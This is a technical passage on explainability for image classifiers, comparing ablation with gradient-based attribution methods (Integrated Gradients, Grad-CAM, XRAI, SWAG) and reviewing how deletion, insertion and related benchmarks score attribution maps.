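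The identity also lets a user divide a group's attribution, such as the 2.7 for a dog's face, among the group's pixels. If the user runs Integrated Gradients with the ablated photograph as the baseline, only the pixels in G change along the path, so all other pixels score 0 and the scores inside G add up to A_G. The division depends on the straight path, so a user still can't predict the effect of ablating one pixel alone from its score.

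### One slope instead of an average

Gradient × input, summed over a group, replaces the average slope with the slope at the intact image. It is the first-order approximation of A_G, so it treats the model as linear between the image and the baseline. The approximation is good if the baseline is close to the image or if the slopes hardly change between the two. Replacing a bright region with grey is a large change, so neither condition is safe to assume.

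The error can be large when the output being attributed is a softmax probability. Suppose a model has two classes and the target class's logit is 4 higher than the other's, entirely because of one region that contributes linearly. The target class's probability is 0.982. Ablating the region lowers it to 0.5, so the region's attribution is 0.482. The probability curve is almost flat at 0.982, with a slope of 0.018, so gradient × input gives only 4 × 0.018 = 0.07. Both methods give 4 if the output is the difference in logits instead.

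For smooth functions, the next term of the approximation corrects for changing slopes:

A_G ≈ Σ d_i × ∂f/∂x_i − ½ × Σ d_i × d_j × ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j

Here d_i is x_i − b_i, and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs in the group, including each value paired with itself. For example, the function a × b, with both groups equal to 1 and baselines of 0, has a slope of 1 for each group, so gradient × input gives the two groups a combined score of 2. Subtracting the correction, ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, leaves the actual joint effect of 1.

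In gradient × input, the score of a merged region is always the sum of its parts' scores, so unlike joint ablation, the method can't reveal interactions between regions.

### Why Integrated Gradients gives a different answer

Integrated Gradients also averages slopes, but it moves all the groups from the baseline to the image together, while ablation moves one group with the rest of the image already in place. With two groups, the possible states form a square with corners "neither", "only a", "only b" and "both". Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal from "neither" to "both". Ablating a measures the change along the side from "only b" to "both", and ablating b measures the change along the side from "only a" to "both". Contributions measured along any single route from "neither" to "both" add up to the total change, but the ablation scores need not, because these two sides belong to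 different routes.

At a = b = 1, the two functions that single-group ablation misjudges give these results:

| Function | Slope for each group at the input | Gradient × input, each group | Integrated Gradients, each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The function min(1, a + b) has a kink where a + b = 1. At the input, a + b is 2, which is past the kink, so the slope is 0. On the diagonal, a + b grows from 0 to 2 and reaches the kink halfway, so the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. For a × b, the slope for a is the current value of b, which grows from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5.

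In these examples, gradient × input matches the ablation scores and Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values. Neither match is general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare methods on min(x₁, x₂), with an input of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Single-group ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
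| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

They report the Integrated Gradients and Shapley results and call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective". The other two rows follow from the formulas. Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the diagonal. Ablation gives each value 1 because setting either to 0 makes the output 0.

A kink doesn't affect the average gradient if the path only crosses it, because a single point doesn't change an average. But for min(x₁, x₂) with both inputs equal to 1, the diagonal path runs along the kink, where neither partial derivative exists. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that the method's attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with those for smooth approximations. A smooth, symmetric version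 of min(x₁, x₂) would give the two inputs equal shares. Ablation doesn't need a smooth approximation, because it compares two outputs that exist regardless of any kinks between them.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients by a list of required properties. Ablation has all of them except completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. With ablation, an input that the model ignores scores 0, inputs with identical roles and values score the same, and the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions.

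### When all the methods agree

If the model is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere, so the choice of path makes no difference. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and ablation then give each group the same score. In the 4 × 4 example, summing gradient × input within each of the four squares gives 2.0, −1.0, 0 and 0.4, which are also the ablation scores. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

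In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a related unification in which occlusion, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and five other methods all fit a simple model to the network around one input. The methods differ in which neighbouring inputs they consider and how they measure the error of the fit, so a disagreement between two of them doesn't mean that either is wrong.

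Agreement between the methods also doesn't prove that a region is informative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts but still help the model cancel noise. For example, suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus the room's lighting, and a pixel on the wall records only the lighting. A good linear model subtracts the wall pixel from the object pixel. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and ablation then all give the wall pixel a nonzero score, although that pixel alone contains no information about the object. The scores correctly describe the model, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the wall differs between classes.

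### Grad-CAM as ablation inside the network

Grad-CAM is also exactly related to ablation in networks such as ResNet-50, which average the last feature maps over all positions and then compute each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. The slope of the logit is therefore the same at every position of a feature map, so without the final ReLU, L(p) is exactly the drop in the logit when all feature maps are set to 0 at position p. The values of L(p) add up to the logit minus its constant term. In the earlier example of 49 positions, ten of which hold evidence of 9.8 for "dog", each of the ten scores 9.8 / 49 = 0.2, and together they give the logit of 2.0.

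This ablates the last layer rather than the photograph. Each position in that layer depends on a large part of the image, so a grey patch changes the features at many positions. A Grad-CAM value at the dog's face can therefore differ from the effect of covering the face.

### What the signs mean

The sign of a plain gradient shows whether the target would rise if a pixel got brighter, not whether the pixel supports the class. Suppose a dog's black nose has a normalised value of −2 and a gradient of −0.1, so brightening it would lower the logit for "dog". The nose is 2 below a baseline of 0, so gradient × input gives (−2) × (−0.1) = +0.2. As in ablation, a positive score means the target is higher with the nose than with the baseline in its place, though here this assumes the slope stays constant between the two. Integrated Gradients follows the same sign convention.

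Captum's routine for plain gradients returns absolute values by default, so positive and negative scores can't cancel when summed over a region. Two pixels with scores of +0.3 and −0.3 sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 0.6, and only the signed sum approximates an ablation score.

Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values in Grad-CAM because they want to locate the target class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without the clipping, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. Captum skips this step by default, so its maps keep negative values. Setting `relu_attributions` to `True` restores the clipping. Captum's general description of Grad-CAM still includes the clipping, so it is worth checking the setting before comparing a Grad-CAM map with negative ablation scores.

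Even signed gradient scores may have unreliable signs for individual pixels. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly on Inception-v3, a large image classifier.

### Resolution, cost and access

| Method | Scores for a 224 × 224 colour photograph | Passes through the network | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient × input | 150,528 | 1 forward, 1 backward | gradients |
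| Integrated Gradients | 150,528 | 20 to 300 of each | gradients |
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 196 | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | gradients and a convolutional layer |
| Ablation with 12 groups | 12 | 13 forward | outputs |

The range for Integrated Gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. The 196 Grad-CAM scores form a 14 × 14 grid. Software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the map look smooth but adds no detail.

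Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as more efficient because perturbing d features takes at least on the order of d runs of the model. That comparison assumes many features. With a dozen regions, ablation takes fewer passes than Integrated Gradients. Having many targets also favors ablation, because gradients usually need another backward pass for each one. With hundreds of superpixels and one target, gradients are more efficient.

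Integrated Gradients scores each pixel, so it can show that the evidence in a dog's face is concentrated on the eyes, while a single ablation of the whole face can't. But the sum of the pixel scores over the face is not the effect of removing the face.

### XRAI: adding up Integrated Gradients over segments

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) found single-pixel scores unreliable, so in *XRAI* they combined gradients with segments. They built functions of two pixels with a sharp peak at the input, so that changing either pixel cut the output by half or more. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of 0, whereas ablation would have given each at least 0.5. How Integrated Gradients divided the total between the pixels depended on the function's behavior far from the peak. The total itself was stable because, by completeness, it equals the difference in output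 between the input and the baseline.

XRAI ranks regions in five steps:

1. Segment the photograph six times with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, from fine to coarse, and discard segments smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Widen each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes its edges.
3. Compute Integrated Gradients from a black and from a white baseline and combine the two maps. With only a black baseline, black pixels would always score 0.
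4. Starting from an empty mask, add the segment with the highest signed score per pixel.
5. Repeat step 4 until the mask covers the picture or no segments remain. The order of the additions is the ranking.

Kapishnikov and colleagues explain the signed sums with a picture of a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to an empty picture raises the probability of "cat" from about 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so they assign the dog −0.4. Completeness fixes the total for the picture at about 0.6, but it doesn't guarantee −0.4 for the dog, because Integrated Gradients introduces both animals together. Ablating the dog measures the change from adding it last, 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

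One test of the rankings starts from a blurred photograph, restores the regions in order of importance and records how much of the original probability returns. Another checks how well the maps cover the labelled objects. Higher values are better on both measures.

| Method | Restoring regions, ResNet-50 | Restoring regions, Inception | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
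| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |

Pooling clearly improved on the pixel scores that XRAI starts from. XRAI outperformed Grad-CAM by a large margin only at locating objects, where maps that follow an object's outline score well whether or not the classifier uses the whole object.

### SWAG: averaging gradients over superpixels

*SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) proposed a much faster method. It computes gradients by guided backpropagation, takes the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels, and averages these values within each of about 300 superpixels. The superpixels come from either standard SLIC or a version that groups pixels by gradient instead of colour.

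These scores have no sign. Guided backpropagation also changes the backward pass so that only non-negative gradients pass through each ReLU. The result is no longer the gradient of the model's output, so the identity that links gradients to ablation doesn't apply.

In a deletion test on ImageNet, Hartley and colleagues blackened pixels in order of importance and averaged the remaining probability, so lower scores are better.

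| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Seconds per image, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, superpixels from gradients | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.07 |
| SWAG, ordinary superpixels | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 | 5.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.03 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | 31.10 |

Guided backpropagation without superpixels scored even better, 0.051 and 0.074. Pooling helped in another test, in which Hartley and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from photographs of dogs and retrained ResNet-50. If the removed pixels were important, accuracy should fall quickly, so lower scores are again better. SWAG scored 0.320. Guided backpropagation scored 0.435, worse than the 0.393 for ranking pixels by their distance from the centre. Its top-ranked pixels disturbed the already trained network, but removing them left enough of the dog for a new network to learn from.

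### Do the impossibility theorems apply to ablation?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, can be no better than guessing at showing how a model responds to small changes in its input. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

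Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For such methods, a model with only one feature must give that feature the score f(x) − f(b). The score depends on two points, and the model can do anything between them. Consider two models of a pixel with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

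The pixel scores 1 in both models. Slightly brightening it raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, so the score cannot distinguish the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a rich class of models, such as ReLU networks, contains such a pair for any two local behaviours a user might want to distinguish. In the worst case, the true positive and true negative rates of any test based on the scores therefore sum to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

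The theorem limits what a user can infer from scores that have the two properties, and Integrated Gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise the result as a proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once.

Single-group ablation is linear but generally not complete, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. The proof still applies because its models are sums of separate functions, and on such models ablation gives the same scores as every complete and linear method. In the example, setting the pixel to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for sets of features with the same kind of model, so grouping pixels doesn't avoid the problem. An ablation score alone can't show whether making a region slightly brighter would raise or lower the target, but the plain gradient can if the change is small enough.

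The theorem does not prevent ablation from showing how much the output changes when a group is removed, because the attribution is that measured change. Integrated Gradients attributions are not guaranteed to equal this change. For min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each group 0.5, although removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on the altered inputs it concerns. This can take many runs if the question covers a range of changes. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing the 10 pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

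## Do group ablation and gradient methods agree in experiments?

A Captum tutorial applies Grad-CAM and group ablation to the same street scene to find what supports a segmentation model's label "bus". The model labels every pixel as background or as one of 20 kinds of object.

For this photograph of 640 × 966 pixels, the segmentation model returns 21 logits per pixel, about 13 million numbers, so there is no single score to explain. The tutorial creates one target by adding up the "bus" logits of the pixels that the model labels "bus" in the intact photograph. That set of pixels stays the same during ablation, even if the model would now label some of them differently. The target therefore excludes pixels that the model assigned to other classes, which a simpler sum over the whole picture would include.

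Grad-CAM's map comes from a late convolutional layer and has 9,680 values (80 × 121). For ablation, the feature mask is the model's own output, so all the pixels labelled "person" form one group and share one attribution. The tutorial illustrates ablation with a picture of a blacked-out train, but the routine works on normalised values and fills each group with ImageNet's average grey.

The bus itself has the strongest attribution. This is expected, because the test covers the bus with grey and then measures how strongly the model still classifies those same pixels as a bus. The tutorial therefore sets the bus's attribution to zero and redraws the map. The new map shows that the background, the people and the train support "bus", while the bicycle has no visible effect.

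The background is a single group, so its score combines the contributions of the road and the buildings. The region labelled "train" may not be a train, because the regions are the model's predictions. The tutorial mentions trucks in the scene, but the model has no truck class, so this region may be a truck or a mislabelled piece of the bus.

The tutorial shows the Grad-CAM map without describing it and gives no numbers for either method. A reader could add up the Grad-CAM values in each of the five regions and compare the two methods' rankings. But both methods would almost certainly rank the bus first, and the other four regions have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated methods would rank them identically by chance in one photograph out of 24, on average.

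### Why comparing maps by eye misleads

People tend to prefer the map that matches their expectations. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of a handwritten zero, but ablation of single pixels did not. The empty middle is a good reason to call the digit a zero, so Integrated Gradients looks like the better method.

They then removed the pixels in the order each map ranked them. Ablation's order changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, and Integrated Gradients' order changed it faster after that. Both maps were useful, since ablation identified the pixels that matter most individually and Integrated Gradients identified a set that matters together.

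A map can also look meaningful but rank regions no better than chance. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu, 2026) tested five attribution methods, none of them ablation, on a vision transformer that identifies mineral grains from microscope images. The methods gave visibly different maps for the same grains. The researchers then removed superpixels from 30 grains, both in the order each map ranked them and in random order. None of the 41 comparisons showed a clear difference, since every 95% confidence interval included zero. With only 30 grains, a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed.

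A very coarse group ablation in the same study gave clearer results. The model takes two pictures of each grain, one in plane-polarised light and one in cross-polarised light. Across 706 correctly classified grains, replacing a whole picture with its average colour lowered the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.28 for the plane-polarised picture and 0.42 for the cross-polarised one.

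### How researchers score a map

The usual scores come from deletion and insertion tests. Suppose a photograph shows two zebras on a patch of savannah and has a "zebra" logit of 5. Either zebra is enough for 4 of the 5 points, and the savannah adds 1. Single-group ablation gives each zebra 0 and the savannah 1, while Integrated Gradients gives each zebra 2 and the savannah 1. A deletion test removes the regions in the order of each ranking:

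| Regions removed | Logit, order from ablation | Logit, order from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| One | 4 | 5 |
| Two | 4 | 1 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |
| Average after removal | 2.67 | 2.00 |

A lower average is better, so Integrated Gradients does better overall, although ablation has the better score after the first step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the regions, most important first. A higher average is better in this test, and the averages are 3.67 for ablation and 4.33 for Integrated Gradients.

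Both tests can also run in the reverse order. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that inserting the most important parts first is the same as deleting the least important parts first, if the fill is the same and the test covers the whole image. Reporting both of these results would therefore add no information.

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, tests the numbers as well as the order. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

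Σ A_i (over i in S) = f(x) − f(x with S set to the baseline)

Ablation always satisfies this for n = 1, because each attribution is the measured drop. For n = 2 it fails on the zebras, whose attributions sum to 0 although removing both lowers the logit by 4. Integrated Gradients predicts that drop correctly, but it also predicts a drop of 2 for removing one zebra, when the actual drop is 0. Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the researchers draw random sets and report the correlation between the equation's two sides.

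Localisation scores measure how many of the top-ranked pixels lie inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. They assume the model should use the object, so a map gets a low score if it correctly shows that the model relies on the background. They also fail when one class fills the picture. Klotz and colleagues note that every map gets a perfect score on an aerial image showing only forest.

Removal with retraining, known as ROAR, deals with the problem that images with deleted pixels are unfamiliar to the model. As Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images and records how far accuracy falls. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because the new network may learn from other parts of the image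 or from the shape of the deleted regions. ROAR therefore measures the information left in the images, which may differ from the information the original network used. It also requires training a new network for every method tested.

### The Sensitivity-n experiment

Ancona and colleagues compared ablation of single input values, replacing each with zero, with Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and two related methods. One of the two was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. They drew 100 random sets of input values for each set size, from one value up to about 80% of the input, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 samples per dataset. The image models ranged from small networks for handwritten digits to Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

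In every experiment, the correlation for ablation was highest for single values and fell steadily as the sets grew. In simple models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend ablation for finding the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many features at once.

The methods agreed almost completely on one task, in which a shallow network judged whether film reviews were positive. The network behaved almost like a linear model, with each word contributing independently of the others, so the correlation was close to its maximum for nearly all set sizes with every method.

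This experiment provides only limited evidence about regions, because random single values are scattered across a picture. The researchers also moved grey squares of different sizes across a photograph, and the resulting map was concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Grouping pixels therefore changes what ablation measures, so a poor result for single values may not apply to segments.

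### The benchmarks of 2022 and 2024

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They did not test plain ablation. The closest methods were LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of LIME that approximates Shapley values), both applied to superpixels.

On the larger photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on one set of measures, while DeepLIFT and two other fine-grained gradient methods did well on another. Grad-CAM uses gradients, but it performed more like KernelSHAP, which perturbs superpixels, than like other gradient methods. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this is due to resolution, since Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP both produce coarse maps.

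Resolution can't be the whole explanation, though. In a closer comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP (which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines) on most measures. But DeepSHAP was clearly better in the test that deletes superpixels, even though that test might seem to favor Grad-CAM's coarse map.

Most measures correlated only weakly with one another. Changing the fill usually mattered less than changing the measure. On ImageNet, the correlation between scores with grey and random fills was 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion. These correlations measure whether the same photographs score high with both fills, not whether the methods keep their order, which changed often in the tests by Blücher and colleagues.

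Gevaert and colleagues also proposed a version of Sensitivity-n for segments. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has so many possible sets of pixels that 100 random ones are a tiny sample. If the photograph is divided into about 100 segments, 100 random sets of segments represent it better. When the researchers repeated each measurement 100 times, the segment version gave much steadier results on large photographs. It also suits group ablation better, because it tests whether the attributions of several regions predict the effect of removing them together.

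In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth fine-tuned classifiers on images with missing patches so that such images would no longer be unfamiliar. They then removed single patches and checked how well the attributions inside each patch matched the effect on the output. They compared 23 attribution methods and found that models designed to be explainable scored higher than standard ones. Ablating the same patches with the same fill would score perfectly on this test, because it makes the same measurement.

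Gradient methods don't reliably agree with each other either. Duan and colleagues used deletion tests to rank eight of them on six convolutional networks and four datasets. The rankings changed with the network, the dataset and the order of removal, but were very similar across stages of the same training run. A result from one network and one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is generally better.

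### Satellite images: sliding windows against gradients

In 2025, Klotz and colleagues compared five methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. Their ablation method was occlusion, which moved a 50 × 50 pixel window across the image 10 pixels at a time and set the covered pixels to zero. LIME used 15 superpixels. The other three methods were Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output score back through the layers.

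The table gives averages over the three collections, except for the times, which come from only one collection. The first column shows how well the attributions of removed pixels match the drop in the output, and the second comes from deleting superpixels. Stability is the worst case when noise slightly alters the image. Higher is better in the first three columns.

| Method | Matching the drop | Deleting superpixels | Stability | Seconds per image |
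|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 2.04 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 28.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Random map | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

On average, all five methods beat a random map on both measures of faithfulness, and occlusion and Grad-CAM score close to each other. The methods differ far more in stability and speed. Occlusion matched the drop best on two collections, but on the third, whose images have ten spectral bands, it scored 0.64 against 0.73 for Grad-CAM. In the superpixel test on that collection, occlusion scored 0.48 and the random map 0.44. This fits the researchers' warning that filling with zero makes little sense for some bands.

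They also tested the measures themselves. A good measure should give much the same result after slight noise and a different one after a disruption that changes the prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stability measure in the table scored 0.79, the two faithfulness measures scored 0.56 and 0.60, and the two localisation measures scored lowest, at 0.51 and 0.52.

The faithfulness measures do badly here because land cover is so redundant. When the most important pixels of a field were removed first, the model's probability for "agricultural land" was still 0.98 after 10% of the image was removed and 0.64 after half was removed. The measures can therefore fail to distinguish a correct ranking from a poor one. On the ten-band images, removing the least important regions first made the superpixel test more reliable, raising its reliability score from 0.64 to 0.75 with the average colour as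 the fill. Removing the most important regions first gave scores of 0.61 with a black fill and 0.58 with random values.

Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it is fast and does well on many measures. This is more a practical recommendation than evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful. On another of their measures, which compares the maps for two classes, a random map scored highest on all three collections.

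### Segmentation models: ablation by grid cells

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) quantified the kind of comparison that the bus tutorial leaves readers to make by eye. They tested three segmentation models on two datasets, PASCAL VOC and SBD. The target was the average probability of a class inside the object's hand-drawn outline. Unlike the sum of logits in the bus example, this average doesn't grow with the object's size.

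Their ablation used a fixed grid of 14 × 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide, instead of segments. One gradient method was a version of Grad-CAM for segmentation. The other, shown in the table below, multiplied gradients and activations position by position, which preserves more detail. The deletion test replaced the top 20% of pixels inside the object with an average value and recorded the relative fall in the target. The insertion test put the same pixels back into a blank image. Stability is the average correlation between the maps before and after small changes, such as noise or a horizontal flip.

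| Measure (higher is better) | Gradients | Grid ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, SBD | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Deletion, PASCAL VOC | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Insertion, SBD | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Insertion, PASCAL VOC | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Stability, SBD | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Stability, PASCAL VOC | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Ablation did about twice as well as the gradient methods on deletion and about half as well on insertion. Sakib and colleagues treat insertion as a secondary check because it tends to favour broad maps. But the lower insertion score also fits what ablation measures, since the cells a classifier needs for its output need not be sufficient on their own.

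The lower stability may come partly from the researchers rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1. If covering a single small cell hardly changes the target, this rescaling magnifies tiny differences between cells.

They also combined the two kinds of evidence. If G is the rescaled gradient score of a pixel and R the rescaled ablation score of its cell, the combined score is

0.65 × G × (1 + 0.35 × R) + 0.35 × R

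A pixel with G = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 0.79. It would score 0.52 with R = 0, and 0.18 with R = 0.5 but no gradient evidence. When the two methods agree, the score is therefore slightly higher than the sum of their separate contributions, in this case by 0.09.

The combined map beat the gradient map in the deletion test in all 17 runs, 11 on SBD and 6 on PASCAL VOC. It was more stable than ablation alone but did worse in the deletion test, and it was much slower to compute than the gradient map because it still needs the ablations. Sakib and colleagues add that the fixed cells can miss thin structures, and that segments that follow the object might capture them.

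One of their other measures is questionable. It removes the highest-scoring pixels outside the object and counts any effect on the target as a fault. But in the bus example, the background and the people did affect the "bus" score, so a map that correctly highlighted the most influential part of the background would do badly on this measure.

### Training a network to do well on the test

If researchers judge maps by insertion and deletion, they can also train a network to produce maps that score well. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did so with a method called Ra-NEM. It ranks single pixels. During training, the method repeats these steps:

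1. A small network assigns a score to every pixel of a photograph.
2. The method picks a number k at random and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring pixels. Random noise in the scores makes it possible to calculate an approximate gradient.
3. It replaces the other pixels with zeros, blur or noise, and runs the classifier, which stays unchanged.
4. It adjusts the small network so that the classifier gives the original class a higher probability.

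Because k varies, the network learns a ranking that works for small and large parts of the image. After training, it needs only one pass per image.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four classifiers. Their score is the insertion average minus the deletion average, with blur as the fill for insertion and zero for deletion. Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) 0.390, and Integrated Gradients 0.374. The difference between perturbation and gradient methods was thus smaller than the gain from training on the test. The order also depended on the classifier. On VGG16, RISE came first and Ra-NEM fifth.

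For one classifier, ConvNeXt, the researchers repeated the test with three fills:

| Fill used in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurred content | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Changing the fill changes the scores a lot but not the order of the methods, which is some reassurance about the choice of fill. The evidence is weaker for Ra-NEM, which was trained with all three fills.

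### High scores from a different computation

A ranking can do very well on an insertion test and still misrepresent the original prediction. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised a ranking for each photograph directly on the insertion test. On ResNet-50, these rankings scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM and 0.480 for RISE, but the maps consisted of scattered fragments.

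Zhang and McMillan suspected that the remaining pixels led the network to the right class through features that had played little part in the original prediction. They call this pathway rerouting, and tested for it by switching off parts of the network:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. In the last block of convolutional layers, find the channel whose removal lowers this probability most, and switch it off. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such channels, each of which responds to a learned pattern.
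3. Repeat step 2 until the probability falls below half its original value.
4. Run the insertion test again with these channels off, and divide the new score by the old one.

If the ranking depends on the features behind the original prediction, the score should fall sharply. The other methods kept between 36% and 46% of their score on ImageNet, while the optimised ranking kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered the score for any method, so the drop depended on which channels were switched off.

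A second test replaced the photograph with an entirely black picture. The optimised mask still made ResNet-50 predict the requested class for 97.1% of the targets. A black picture contains no evidence for any class, so the evidence must have come from the pattern of the mask.

There was a hint of the problem in the deletion test, where the optimised ranking scored 0.207 on ResNet-50, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139. Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks optimisation steps that would push the network's activations further from their values for the intact photograph. With the strictest version, the insertion score on ResNet-50 fell to 0.590, still above Grad-CAM's, and the share that remained after the channels were removed fell to 42%. Black pictures then produced the requested class in only 0.1% of cases.

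These tests don't set a threshold for an acceptable explanation, and switching off channels can itself put a network in an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, a similar test that removed image tokens barely distinguished the optimised ranking from two established methods, although the black pictures still exposed that ranking.

Single-group ablation is much less open to this kind of exploitation, because its regions come from a mask fixed in advance and it doesn't search for a pattern that raises the score. But the finding matters for any comparison that treats the insertion score as proof of faithfulness. On the channel test with ResNet-50, RISE and Grad-CAM were close: RISE kept 38% of its score and Grad-CAM kept 43%. Neither perturbation nor gradients as such caused the rerouting.

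### Do deletion tests favour ablation?

Ablation covers a region and records the drop in the target output. A deletion test grades an attribution map by doing the same. If both use the same regions, fill and target, no method can beat ablation on the first step, because ablation has already measured which single removal causes the largest drop. Doing best on this step doesn't show whether the drop reflects the region's content.

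Group ablation and the deletion test are also subject to the same errors. Suppose a grey patch on a plain wall creates an edge that confuses the classifier. Ablation gives the wall a high attribution, so the deletion test covers the wall first. The target output falls again, and the test confirms the attribution. The grid ablation of Sakib and colleagues had an advantage of this kind, since the test also covered pixels and measured the same average probability used to calculate the ablation scores.

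Ablation doesn't do better in every deletion test. In the zebra example, it did worse over the full test because it missed the redundancy between the animals. The size of the removed parts matters too. When Zhang and McMillan removed pixels from ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had a deletion score of 0.065 and RISE had 0.125, where lower is better. In the insertion test, where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.154 and RISE 0.480. Removing the scattered pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest disrupts the classifier quickly, but the classifier can't recognise the object from those pixels alone.

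One way to address the objection is to test the map with a fill that the ablation did not use. If the ablation used grey, the test can use blur or inpainting, so that artefacts caused only by grey no longer favour the ablation map. This doesn't remove errors that the fills share, such as a visible outline of the missing object.

Another option is to use models trained on masked images, as in the benchmark of Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth. Images with holes are then normal input for the model, so a drop in the target is more likely to come from the missing content. As with any retraining, the results apply to the new model rather than the original. The test is also still circular because it removes patches.

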